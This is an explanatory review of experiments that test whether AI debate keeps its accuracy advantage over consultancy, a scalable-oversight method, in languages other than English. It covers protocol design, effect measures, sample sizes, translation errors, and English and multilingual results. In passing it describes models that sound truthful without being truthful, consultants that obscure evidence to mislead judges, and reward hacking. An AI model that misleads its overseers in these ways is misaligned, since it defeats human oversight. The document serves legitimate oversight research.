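# Does AI debate keep its accuracy advantage in languages other than English?

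## What are debate and consultancy, and what would it mean for the advantage to survive a change of language?

In debate and consultancy, a judge, who is a person or a weaker AI model, tries to get a correct answer from an AI model that knows more than the judge. In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy, one AI model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question the model. Researchers use consultancy as the baseline for debate. They put the same questions through both and compare how often the judge picks the correct answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) lists three sets of experiments, all in English, in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. Few researchers have repeated the comparison in other languages, where the models may argue less well, the judge may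 read less well, or both may do about as well as in English.

### Why a judge needs help

Developers train AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high scores. When raters cannot tell good answers from bad ones, training yields models that sound truthful without necessarily being truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Approving a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. Scalable oversight is the search for training procedures that keep human feedback accurate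 as models overtake human experts.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. A judge who could not find the flaw in an AI's argument might recognise it once an equally capable opposing AI points it out. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A change of language could weaken that assumption if the opponent states the refutation badly or the judge fails to follow it. The change could also harm consultancy as much as debate, or more.

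To test debate on today's models, researchers need questions with known answers and a judge at some disadvantage. They can create the disadvantage by letting only the debaters read a source text, which is called information asymmetry, or by giving everyone the same information and using a less capable model as judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Some of their tasks were built around an article that only the debaters could read, and others, such as mathematics and logic problems, had no article.

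### One question under both protocols

In an invented example, a judge must decide why the pilot in a long science-fiction story turns the ship around. Answer A, the correct one, is that the pilot wants to pick up a stranded colleague. Answer B is that the pilot wants to escape a patrol. The judge has the question and the two answers but not the story. The steps below follow the design in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024).

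In the debate, the experimenters assign answer A to one copy of a model and answer B to another. Both copies have the full story and nearly identical instructions. In the first round, each writes up to 150 words without seeing the other's argument. Each may quote the story. A program marks the quotations that match the text, and the judge is told to trust only those. In the second and third rounds, the debaters see the earlier rounds and can attack each other's arguments. If the debater for B quotes a line in which the pilot worries about the patrol, the debater for A can reply with the next line, in which the patrol has already left. After three rounds, the judge reads the whole transcript, at most 900 words, and chooses A or B. In an interactive variant, the judge may also comment or ask questions after each round.

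In the consultancy, a single copy of the model has the story and argues for one assigned answer. It writes up to 300 words per round, so the judge reads about as much argument as in the debate. The judge asks a question, the consultant responds, and after three rounds the judge chooses A or B. The judge does not know whether the consultant has the right answer. If the consultant is arguing for B, the judge sees the line about the departed patrol only if one of its questions happens to draw it out. Khan and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one, and averaged the judge's accuracy.

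In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human judges gave each answer a probability and chose when to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the session. This rewarded them for reporting their real confidence and keeping sessions short. AI judges tend to favour whichever answer or speaker is in a particular position, so Khan and colleagues had them judge each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time. Order consistency is how often a judge gives the same verdict after the swap.

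### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

In half of consultancies, the model must argue for an answer that the experimenters know to be false. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, gave two reasons for this. A debate always has one side arguing for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, so an even split makes consultancy comparable, with neither answer more likely to be right before the arguing starts. The split also imitates a bad case of RLHF, in which a persuasive model is wrong and the rater cannot tell.

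*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates a further reason with a thought experiment in which the model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given this choice on grade-school mathematics, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A perfectly gullible judge would therefore score above 90% without providing any oversight. If the answer were assigned at random, the same judge would score 50%.

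Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that a win for debate amounts to showing that hearing both sides every time beats hearing only the wrong side half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that consultancy becomes artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse. In their own baseline, open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it produced.

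Comparing consultancy across languages is complicated because its accuracy is an average of two quite different numbers. In an invented example, a judge is right 90% of the time when the consultant is right and 46% when the consultant is wrong, for an average of 68%. If the same judge trusts consultants more in another language, the two figures might become 95% and 35%, for an average of 65%. Debate would then look better by comparison, even if the debates had not improved. A clumsier consultant could make debate look worse by comparison, because its false arguments would mislead fewer judges.

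Direct answering is a baseline in which the judge answers without hearing any arguments. Under information asymmetry, a judge who answers directly is close to guessing. Debate then has an unfair advantage because it gives the judge new information, so experimenters did not rely on this baseline alone. When the judge can see everything the debaters see, direct answering measures how hard the question is for the judge unaided, and a protocol that cannot beat it is of little use. Kenton and colleagues add a version in which the judge also reads the article, which gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. Testing direct answering in each language helps show whether a judge struggles with the questions themselves or with the arguments about them.

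### Low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts

A low-resource language is one with little text or labelled data available for training models. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found that researchers use the term for languages short of labelled data, digital text, software tools, native speakers or trained linguists. Researchers count Quechua as low-resource even though it has millions of speakers.

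Many multilingual studies use a scale from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), which sorts languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, by how much labelled and unlabelled data they have. Studies differ on which classes count as low-resource. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025), a set of exam questions in 42 languages, counts classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as mid-resource and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) places most low-resource languages in classes 0 to 3, so Afrikaans, which is in class 3, is mid-resource under the first definition but could be low-resource under the second. The same work argues that the amount of text a language has in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, is a better guide than the size of its Wikipedia.

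A non-Latin script is any writing system other than the Latin alphabet, such as Devanagari, Arabic or Chinese characters. Both high-resource and low-resource languages can have Latin or non-Latin scripts. In the classification of Singh and colleagues, Spanish is high-resource and uses the Latin alphabet, Chinese is high-resource with a non-Latin script, Swahili is low-resource and uses the Latin alphabet, and Amharic is low-resource with its own Ge'ez script. Of the 13 low-resource languages on their list, 8 use the Latin alphabet, and 7 of the 19 high-resource languages do not. If researchers compared only English and Amharic, they could not separate the effect of scarce data from the effect of script.

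### Measuring whether the advantage survives

The debate advantage in a language L is judge accuracy under debate minus judge accuracy under consultancy, on the same questions in that language:

A(L) = accuracy under debate in L − accuracy under consultancy in L

When the language changes from English to L, the advantage shrinks by A(English) − A(L). A negative value means it grows. The comparison is cleanest when the models stay the same and everything they read and write, including the source text, is in L.

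Suppose that judges in English score 80% after debate and 68% after consultancy, so that A(English) is 12 points. All figures in this paragraph are invented. If another language yields 70% and 58%, judges make more mistakes in that language, but the advantage is still 12 points. If it yields 65% and 59%, the advantage has shrunk to 6 points. If it yields 56% and 60%, the advantage has turned negative, and consultancy is the better choice in that language. A report that accuracy after debate is lower in Hindi than in English fits all three cases, because it leaves out accuracy after consultancy.

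The case with 65% and 59% is worth working through, because the size of the loss depends on the scale.

| Invented example | English | Language L |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under debate | 80% | 65% |
| Accuracy under consultancy | 68% | 59% |
| Debate advantage, in percentage points | 12 | 6 |
| Debate advantage, in log-odds | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Ratio of above-chance accuracy | 30/18 = 1.67 | 15/9 = 1.67 |

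In percentage points, debate's advantage is the number of additional correct verdicts it gives per hundred questions compared with consultancy, which is 12 in English and 6 in L. Someone deciding whether debate is worth the resources it takes in L needs the figure for L. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, recommend the probability scale for similar reasons in public health, where what matters in practice is how many people a risk affects.

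The log-odds of an accuracy p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), the ratio of right verdicts to wrong ones. It is useful for comparing effects that start from different baselines. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a given improvement in log-odds adds fewer percentage points near the top of the range than near the middle. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) calls this compression and warns that it can create a difference between groups on the probability scale even when the underlying effect is the same. Compression cannot explain the difference between languages in the invented example. If debate had kept its English benefit of 0.63 in log-odds, its accuracy in L would have been about 73%, compared with 59% for consultancy, and the advantage would have grown to 14 points.

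The last row of the table divides debate's gain over the 50% accuracy expected from guessing by consultancy's gain. This ratio helps distinguish harm to debate in particular from harm to judging in general. Suppose the judge in L understands nothing on a random half of the questions and guesses, but performs exactly as in English on the rest. Accuracy then falls halfway to 50%, from 80% to 65% for debate and from 68% to 59% for consultancy. Debate's advantage halves from 12 points to 6, but the ratio stays the same because both protocols lose half their gain. The ratio is a poor measure when consultancy accuracy is close to 50%, because the divisor is then close to zero.

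An effect on a probability can be constant on one scale and vary on another. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) treats this mathematically. Berrington de González and Cox explain that no transformation of the scale can remove a reversal of sign, so a negative advantage in L is negative in points, in log-odds and in any other sensible unit.

### How many judgments it takes

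Changes of this size are hard to detect. There are four cells in the experiment, one for each protocol in each language, and each accuracy carries its own sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to tell two models apart. Extended to four independent accuracies, with an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point change at the 5% significance level, it gives

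n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.59 × 0.41) / 0.06² ≈ 1,850

independent judgments per cell, or about 7,400 in all. Detecting the 12-point advantage in English would take only about 206 per cell. The change is half as large, which multiplies the requirement by four, and it involves four uncertain accuracies where the English advantage involves two, which slightly more than doubles it again.

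Existing English experiments are much smaller than this. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions for each of nine tasks, and Khan and colleagues used sets of 400 and 291 questions with AI judges. In the invented example, with 400 independent judgments per cell, the smallest change a researcher could reliably detect is about 13 points, which is more than the entire English advantage. A small multilingual experiment that finds no significant change therefore does not show that the advantage survives.

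Reusing the same questions in all four cells usually lowers the requirement. Some questions are easy in every cell, and comparing verdicts question by question removes that shared difficulty from the error. Miller shows that such pairing reduces the variance of a difference whenever the two sets of scores are positively correlated. With four cells, pairing may not help, because two of the six correlations, those between debate in one language and consultancy in the other, increase the variance when positive. If all six were 0.5, the requirement would fall by half, to about 930 questions, each judged in all four cells.

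Repeating each judgment and averaging the results also helps, since AI models often answer the same question differently on different runs. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that this run-to-run noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions in paired comparisons. Wang calculates that on a test of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

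In a parallel test set, which has the same questions in several languages, the translations of a question are not independent, and treating them as if they were can understate the error. Miller shows this for MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school mathematics problems in ten languages. The standard error of the average score was 0.86 points when all 2,500 items were treated as independent, and 1.62 when the translations of each problem were grouped. One remedy is to resample whole questions, with all their variants, when estimating the error, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrases.

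### What else can look like an effect of language

A large enough sample does not protect against faulty questions. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM after noticing that strong models did surprisingly badly in French. GPT5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Some translations had changed the problem. In German, a question about how many girls were not in the scouts had lost its "not", and "5 less" had become "5 times less". The program that extracted answers also misread numbers written in the French style. After the researchers corrected the questions and the program, the gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, with GPT5 scoring 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French.

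In a debate experiment, translation errors can shrink the measured advantage even if the judge and the debaters perform as well as before. Suppose mistranslation makes the wrong answer right in a share e of the questions, while the answer key stays the same and the judge is as accurate about the translated text as about the original. Accuracy above chance then shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e under both protocols, and so does A(L). Errors in 8% of the questions would reduce a 12-point advantage to about 10 points. Errors in a quarter of them would turn 80% and 68% into 65% and 59%, the figures in the invented example. A judge who guesses on half the questions would produce the same figures, so someone has to read the translations to tell the two causes apart.

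Memorised questions distort the English results in the comparison. Michael and colleagues took their questions from public-domain science fiction and thought it likely that the stories were in GPT-4's training data. This did no harm in their experiment because the judges were people and GPT-4 acted only as a debater, with the full text in front of it. But an AI judge that remembers the story is no longer at a disadvantage to the debaters, and may answer correctly in English regardless of the arguments. That raises accuracy in both English debate and English consultancy, leaving less room for a difference between them. If the memory does not carry over to the translated question, debate's advantage can appear larger in the other language. Khan and colleagues used direct answering, in which the judge sees neither the story nor any argument, to help detect memorisation. A judge who scores well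 above 50% this way probably knows the answer from somewhere else.

Some questions also depend on knowledge of a particular culture. Singh and colleagues had annotators review 2,850 questions from MMLU, a widely used English exam benchmark, and found that 28% required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge, mostly about the West. Translating a question about voting in the United States into Yoruba doesn't change the facts needed to answer it, and a model may handle Yoruba well but fail to connect the question to facts it learned from English text. Writing new questions for each language would avoid this, but the test set would no longer be parallel, so a difference in A(L) could come from a difference in difficulty. Singh and colleagues label the culture-dependent questions so that researchers can score them separately. They also found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did better on machine-translated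 Yoruba questions than on human-translated ones, probably because much of the Yoruba in their training data was itself machine-translated. A test set with poor translations can therefore overstate how well a model handles text that people write in a low-resource language.

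## When does debate beat consultancy in English?

In the clearest English results, debate beat consultancy by about 10 percentage points. In those experiments, the judge could not read the text under discussion or had to rely on the speakers for evidence about a contested claim. When the judge can see everything the debaters see, the results range from a solid gain to a clear loss. If debate shows no advantage in Hindi, therefore, the change of language may have removed it, or the same models and questions might have shown none in English either.

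### Stories the judge could not read

In the earliest experiments with people, which Parrish and colleagues ran in 2022, debaters argued over questions about long texts from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to Kenton and colleagues.

Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates on the same test. Their judges were people who could not see the story, and skilled human debaters stood in for future AI systems. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has also read the story can show the judge that evidence. But debate no longer helped when GPT-4 replaced the human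 debaters, so the protocol alone did not produce the gain.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate between AIs beat consultancy for every kind of judge. After debate, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they answered directly. Human judges did better than AI judges under all protocols.

Kenton and colleagues then extended the comparison to nine tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as debater and consultant, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. On the three tasks with a hidden article, debate also beat direct answering by judges who hadn't read the article, but not by judges who had. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science, debate had a small advantage or none over a weaker judge answering directly.

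In another setup, the models chose which answer to defend. Under consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Compared with consultancy, the judge was slightly less accurate under debate when the model had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had chosen incorrectly.

### Contested claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and consultancy on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have strong opinions, unlike a story they have never read. Experts had checked the study's 121 claims against scientific papers. The judges were 68 English speakers in the United States, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o acted as debater and consultant and had reference sources to cite. Judges could ask questions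 in each of three rounds.

In 448 sessions under each protocol, judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. Their first guesses had been right 63.2% and 61.4% of the time, respectively, so only debate improved their accuracy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points among judges with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

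Judges were right in 84% of consultancy sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. These percentages come from adding up the researchers' session counts.

One AI judge in the same study shows how low accuracy under consultancy can inflate debate's advantage. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was right 70.7% of the time after debate, about as often as GPT-4o or the human judges. Its debate advantage was the largest of any judge, at 19.0 points, so its accuracy under consultancy was about 52%, close to what a judge would score by guessing or by believing every consultant.

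Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Many of the researchers work in Argentina, but all participants spoke English as their first language, so the results belong to the English benchmark. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned one copy as a consultant, and chose again. They were at a disadvantage because they did not know the field, not because a source text was hidden from them.

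Accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a statistically significant change. The debate advantage, which compares only the final accuracies, was 8.9 points.

That estimate is much less certain than one based on all 507 participants would be, because the researchers divided them among five conditions. The published percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the debate advantage runs from about −6 to 24 points. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which accounts for part of the contrast between its large gain and the consultancy group's slight loss.

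Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of the AI judges in the study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, but the researchers did not test it with consultancy, so its debate advantage is unknown. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate, a loss that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068), and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. Its debate advantage was therefore 2.4 points, even though it was more accurate before hearing any arguments. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest judge, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate. A multilingual experiment that reported only the debate advantage would not show losses like these.

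### Two studies of code and logic with opposite results

In all the human experiments above, exactly one of the two answers was right. In practice, an AI system may produce several answers that are all wrong. Elasky and Nakasako tested that case in February 2026, in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*. Their debaters wrote their own solutions to programming tasks and to visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI test. A weaker model then judged whether each solution was correct. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini's solutions, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B's.

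Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 of 16 combinations of models, tasks and formats, tied with it in four and more accurate in one. Debate lost accuracy because judges approved wrong solutions. In one format, two GPT-5-mini debaters each defended their own program. The judge approved 90% of wrong programs after debate, 39% after hearing two separate consultants and 30% after seeing the programs with no arguments. When both programs were wrong, the judge's verdict was correct 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right.

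The programming tasks may have contributed to the result. Of the 1,140 tasks in the original test set, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Elasky and Nakasako repaired the set before the final experiments, and the repairs raised the judges' accuracy by 20 to 25 points. Both GPT-5-mini debaters then solved the problem in 82% of rounds, so there were few wrong answers for a debate to expose.

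In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported a much better result for debate. They used harder problems, from competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, and mostly stronger models. Their debate format was also looser than in the earlier experiments, because the two models didn't have to take opposing sides. One model proposed a solution, and a second model, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. The baseline was open consultancy, which had only the proposer.

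The judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each F1 score combines the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies with the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right. The table gives debate's gain over consultancy for each pair of models, in macro-F1 and in plain accuracy. The last column gives the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

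| Debater and judge | Problems | Solved by judge alone | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Gain in accuracy (points) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 14.0 | 7.6 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | 14.0 | 10.8 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | 15.7 | 10.9 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
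| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 0.6 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The whole gain came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

The gain depended on how the judge's instructions were worded. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better under consultancy. If rewording an English prompt can nearly halve the gain, translating the prompt might change it too. A multilingual experiment would need to try several prompts in each language to separate the effect of language from the effect of prompt wording.

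Another debate researcher objected that macro-F1 could unfairly favour debate. Consultancy makes judges more likely to approve solutions, and lopsided verdicts lower macro-F1 even when the judge is no worse at telling right from wrong. For example, if half of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random has about 0.40, although both are right half the time.

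Elasky and Nakasako replied that plain accuracy has the opposite fault when most solutions are correct. Under consultancy, Opus 4.5 approved every solution and still reached 60.8% accuracy, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378. They also calculated that the difference in approval rates could explain only about 1 point of the larger Qwen judge's 14-point gain in macro-F1. That judge approved 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy, and random verdicts at those rates would have a macro-F1 of 0.498 and 0.487.

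They then repeated the comparison with Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions that judges approve minus the share of incorrect solutions they approve. It is zero for any judge who decides at random. Debate kept a significant lead in every pair where macro-F1 had shown one. This answers the objection that the gains are an artefact, but their size still depends on the measure. They are roughly a quarter to a half smaller in plain accuracy, which most other debate experiments use.

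The same researcher objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like the judge's assistant than a debate opponent. Elasky and Nakasako accepted that their format is not adversarial. The May result therefore shows that an independent check helps some judges, but it is weaker evidence about debates with assigned sides.

The models, problems, format and measure all changed between the February and May studies, so the reversal cannot be attributed to any one of them. But Qwen3-4B was a judge in both studies, and debate did not help it in either.

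### How capable must the judge be?

Elasky and Nakasako summarise the later results as showing that debate helps once the judge is above a capability threshold. Above it, the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic wrote. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good at the task. Those judges also checked less when a critic was present and tended to summarise the critic's view.

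No single test score marks the threshold. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone and gained 14.0 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59.0% of the programming problems alone and gained almost nothing. On mathematics problems added later, debate raised gpt-oss-20B's accuracy by a significant 5.0 points over consultancy. The same judge can therefore be below the threshold in one subject and above it in another. It might also be above the threshold in English and below it in Amharic, but none of these experiments tested that.

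Even in mathematics, debate beat consultancy only because the consultant's arguments made the judge worse. The macro-F1 of gpt-oss-20B was 0.750 when the judge saw the solution with no arguments, 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy.

The threshold also rests on only five pairs of models in the paper, or eight once mathematics is included. Debater and judge always came from the same family of models, so they may share blind spots. The judges may also check less thoroughly than the table suggests. On programming problems, the larger Qwen judge approved 87.5% of correct solutions when the critic was right about them and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder problems, which mislead both critic and judge, but Elasky and Nakasako suspect that judges often just follow the critic.

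Other evidence supports the idea that better judges get more from debate. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), judges with higher general capability were more successful when models debated questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat falsehoods.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a model on an AI judge's verdicts and weakened the judge in some runs. An extra rebuttal, in which the model answered its critic, helped the weakened judge most. Training with the weakened judge and the rebuttal reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. More debate may make up for some of a judge's weakness, at least when the debaters are learning from the verdicts. Elasky and colleagues, who did no training, found no such benefit from rebuttals.

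By 2026, researchers were studying the limits of debate, for example in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026). Some were also looking for alternatives. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed on a graduate-level exam question and one of them was right. In debate, each model defended its answer for five turns. In the cooperative protocol, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judges were two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

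Judges were right 62.1% of the time after the cooperative protocol, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two models with no exchange between them, and 49.2% after debate. Alone, they were right only 19.6% of the time, because the questions had more than two options. One of the two answers under debate was always correct, so a judge could have scored 50% by choosing between them at random. On average, then, the debates helped these judges only by narrowing the options to two. Accuracy varied widely, however. With one pair of debaters, GPT-4o-mini scored 69.2% on science questions and 32.6% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test.

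The cooperative protocol gets its higher score by leaving little for the judge to decide. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer almost every time. A judge who always accepted the answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The protocol also relies on both models working toward the truth, whereas debate is meant to work even when one of them is not. When Jiang and colleagues tried more capable judges with one of the pairs, the cooperative protocol went from leading debate by 6.3 points to trailing it by about 3.

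### Conditions that a change of language could disturb

The English results suggest three conditions for debate to beat consultancy by making judges more accurate, rather than because consultancy misleads them. How far each condition holds in other languages would need to be tested separately.

The judge must be able to follow the arguments, which is harder than reading one answer because the judge has to keep conflicting claims apart and compare them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that current training prepares models better for answering questions than for judging debates, since developers mostly test question answering and users mostly ask for it. If so, the ability to judge debates may be fragile even in English. A judge that loses it in another language may fall back on summarising, as gpt-oss-20B did with programming problems, or on trusting whoever sounds confident.

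The debaters must also have information or ability that the judge lacks. If they have a text hidden from the judge, they keep this advantage in any language they can read. If their advantage is greater ability, it depends on how much better they are than the judge in the language of the debate. As an invented example, suppose that in English a critic classifies 85% of solutions correctly and the judge 70%. If these figures fall to 72% and 68% in another language, the critic can add little. If they fall to 82% and 55%, the critic can add more than in English, and debate could help more, provided that the judge can still use the criticism.

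Finally, the judge needs claims that it can check. In the experiments with hidden stories, a program confirmed that quotations came from the text. In the programming experiments, a critic could name an input on which the proposed program would fail, and the judge could work through it. A failing input is the same in every language, but the judge still has to understand what a quotation means in the story. If the story is in English and the debate is in Hindi, even a faithful translation of a line will fail an exact match, so the program can't distinguish it from an invented quotation.

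## What have experiments with debate in several languages found?

Researchers have run debates between AI models in many languages, but apparently nobody has published judge accuracy under both debate and consultancy on the same questions in each language. The debate advantage A(L) is therefore unknown outside English. *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026) comes closest, reporting gains from multilingual debate over single experts. In other multilingual experiments, one model questions another, or several models discuss a question until they agree.

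### Debates between models that disagree

In Ranaldi and Ranaldi's framework, two expert models evaluate a question. If they disagree, each defends the answer it gave rather than an assigned one, and a weaker third model, the "blind" judge, picks the winner. On six tasks, covering multilingual questions and questions that combine text with other media, such as images, debate consistently beat single-expert baselines. Ranaldi and Ranaldi also report that fine-tuning expert models on the judge's decisions improved the experts' reasoning without human-labelled answers.

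The abstract lists no languages and includes no accuracy figures. "Consistently" may mean that debate helped on each of the six tasks when results were averaged across languages, so it may not have helped in every language.

The judge decides by "dialectic argumentation", a method that both researchers had used earlier without debaters. In *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations*, Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2025) gave a single model a question and five Wikipedia passages, which could be in different languages. The model extracted the relevant parts, explained how each passage related to the question, weighed them against one another and then answered. In one example, the question is how many queens England has had. The model has to notice that a passage about 13 monarchs does not give the number of queens, and that another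 passage gives it as eight.

Dialectic argumentation helped large models but not small ones. Averaged over three multilingual test sets, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 57.4% with ordinary use of the passages to 64.8% with dialectic argumentation. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, went from 53.1% to 52.8%, and the 1B version fell from 46.9% to 45.0%. The 8B model benefited only after training on worked examples from stronger models, which raised its accuracy to 58.5%. A weak debate judge might have the same difficulty, perhaps only in some languages.

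### The same design with images

Ranaldi and Ranaldi's design closely resembles that of *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), which tested debate on questions about images and did not compare languages. Adhikari and Lapata used four vision-language models as experts, each with about 7 billion parameters. For each pair of experts, they kept only the questions that the two answered differently. Each expert described the image and then defended its answer for two rounds.

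The judge was a text-only model, so it had to rely on the experts' descriptions of the image and their arguments. It was instructed to list each expert's premises, score them from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility, and keep those with top marks. It then checked the remaining premises against the same expert's description. On multiple-choice questions, it could reject both experts' answers.

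In the consultancy condition, a single expert argued for its own answers to the same questions while the judge questioned it. The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions across three test sets. Each expert's debate figure covers the debates it took part in.

| Expert | Expert's own answer | After consultancy | After debate | Debate advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | 12.8 |
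| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 0.6 |

Accuracy after debate hardly depended on the expert, while accuracy after consultancy rose with the expert's own accuracy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore largest with the least accurate expert and almost disappeared with the most accurate one. In consultancy, every expert except Qwen2.5-VL persuaded the judge more often than it was right, while in debate, experts won roughly as often as they were right.

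A similar pattern could arise across languages. If one expert is poor at Swahili and its opponent is good, consultancy with the poor expert will be less accurate than in English while debate may stay as accurate, and debate's advantage will look larger in Swahili. If both experts are poor at Swahili, debate may become less accurate too. Ranaldi and Ranaldi's overall gains are consistent with either case.

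The judge in the image experiment had 32 billion parameters, more than four times as many as each expert, and was weaker only because it couldn't see the image. A multilingual question in plain text has no image to withhold, so the judge must have some other disadvantage. If that disadvantage is being worse at the language, the judge will have trouble reading the arguments, a problem Adhikari and Lapata's judge didn't have.

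Adhikari and Lapata also trained models on the judge's explanations and tested the models on questions left out of the training. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model that had taken no part in the debates, improved from 45.3% to 52.1% when trained on explanations from debates. It fell to 43.4% when trained on explanations from consultancy, although consultancy had produced about twice as many. LLaVA-OneVision improved from 63.2% to 67.5% with debate and to 65.0% with consultancy.

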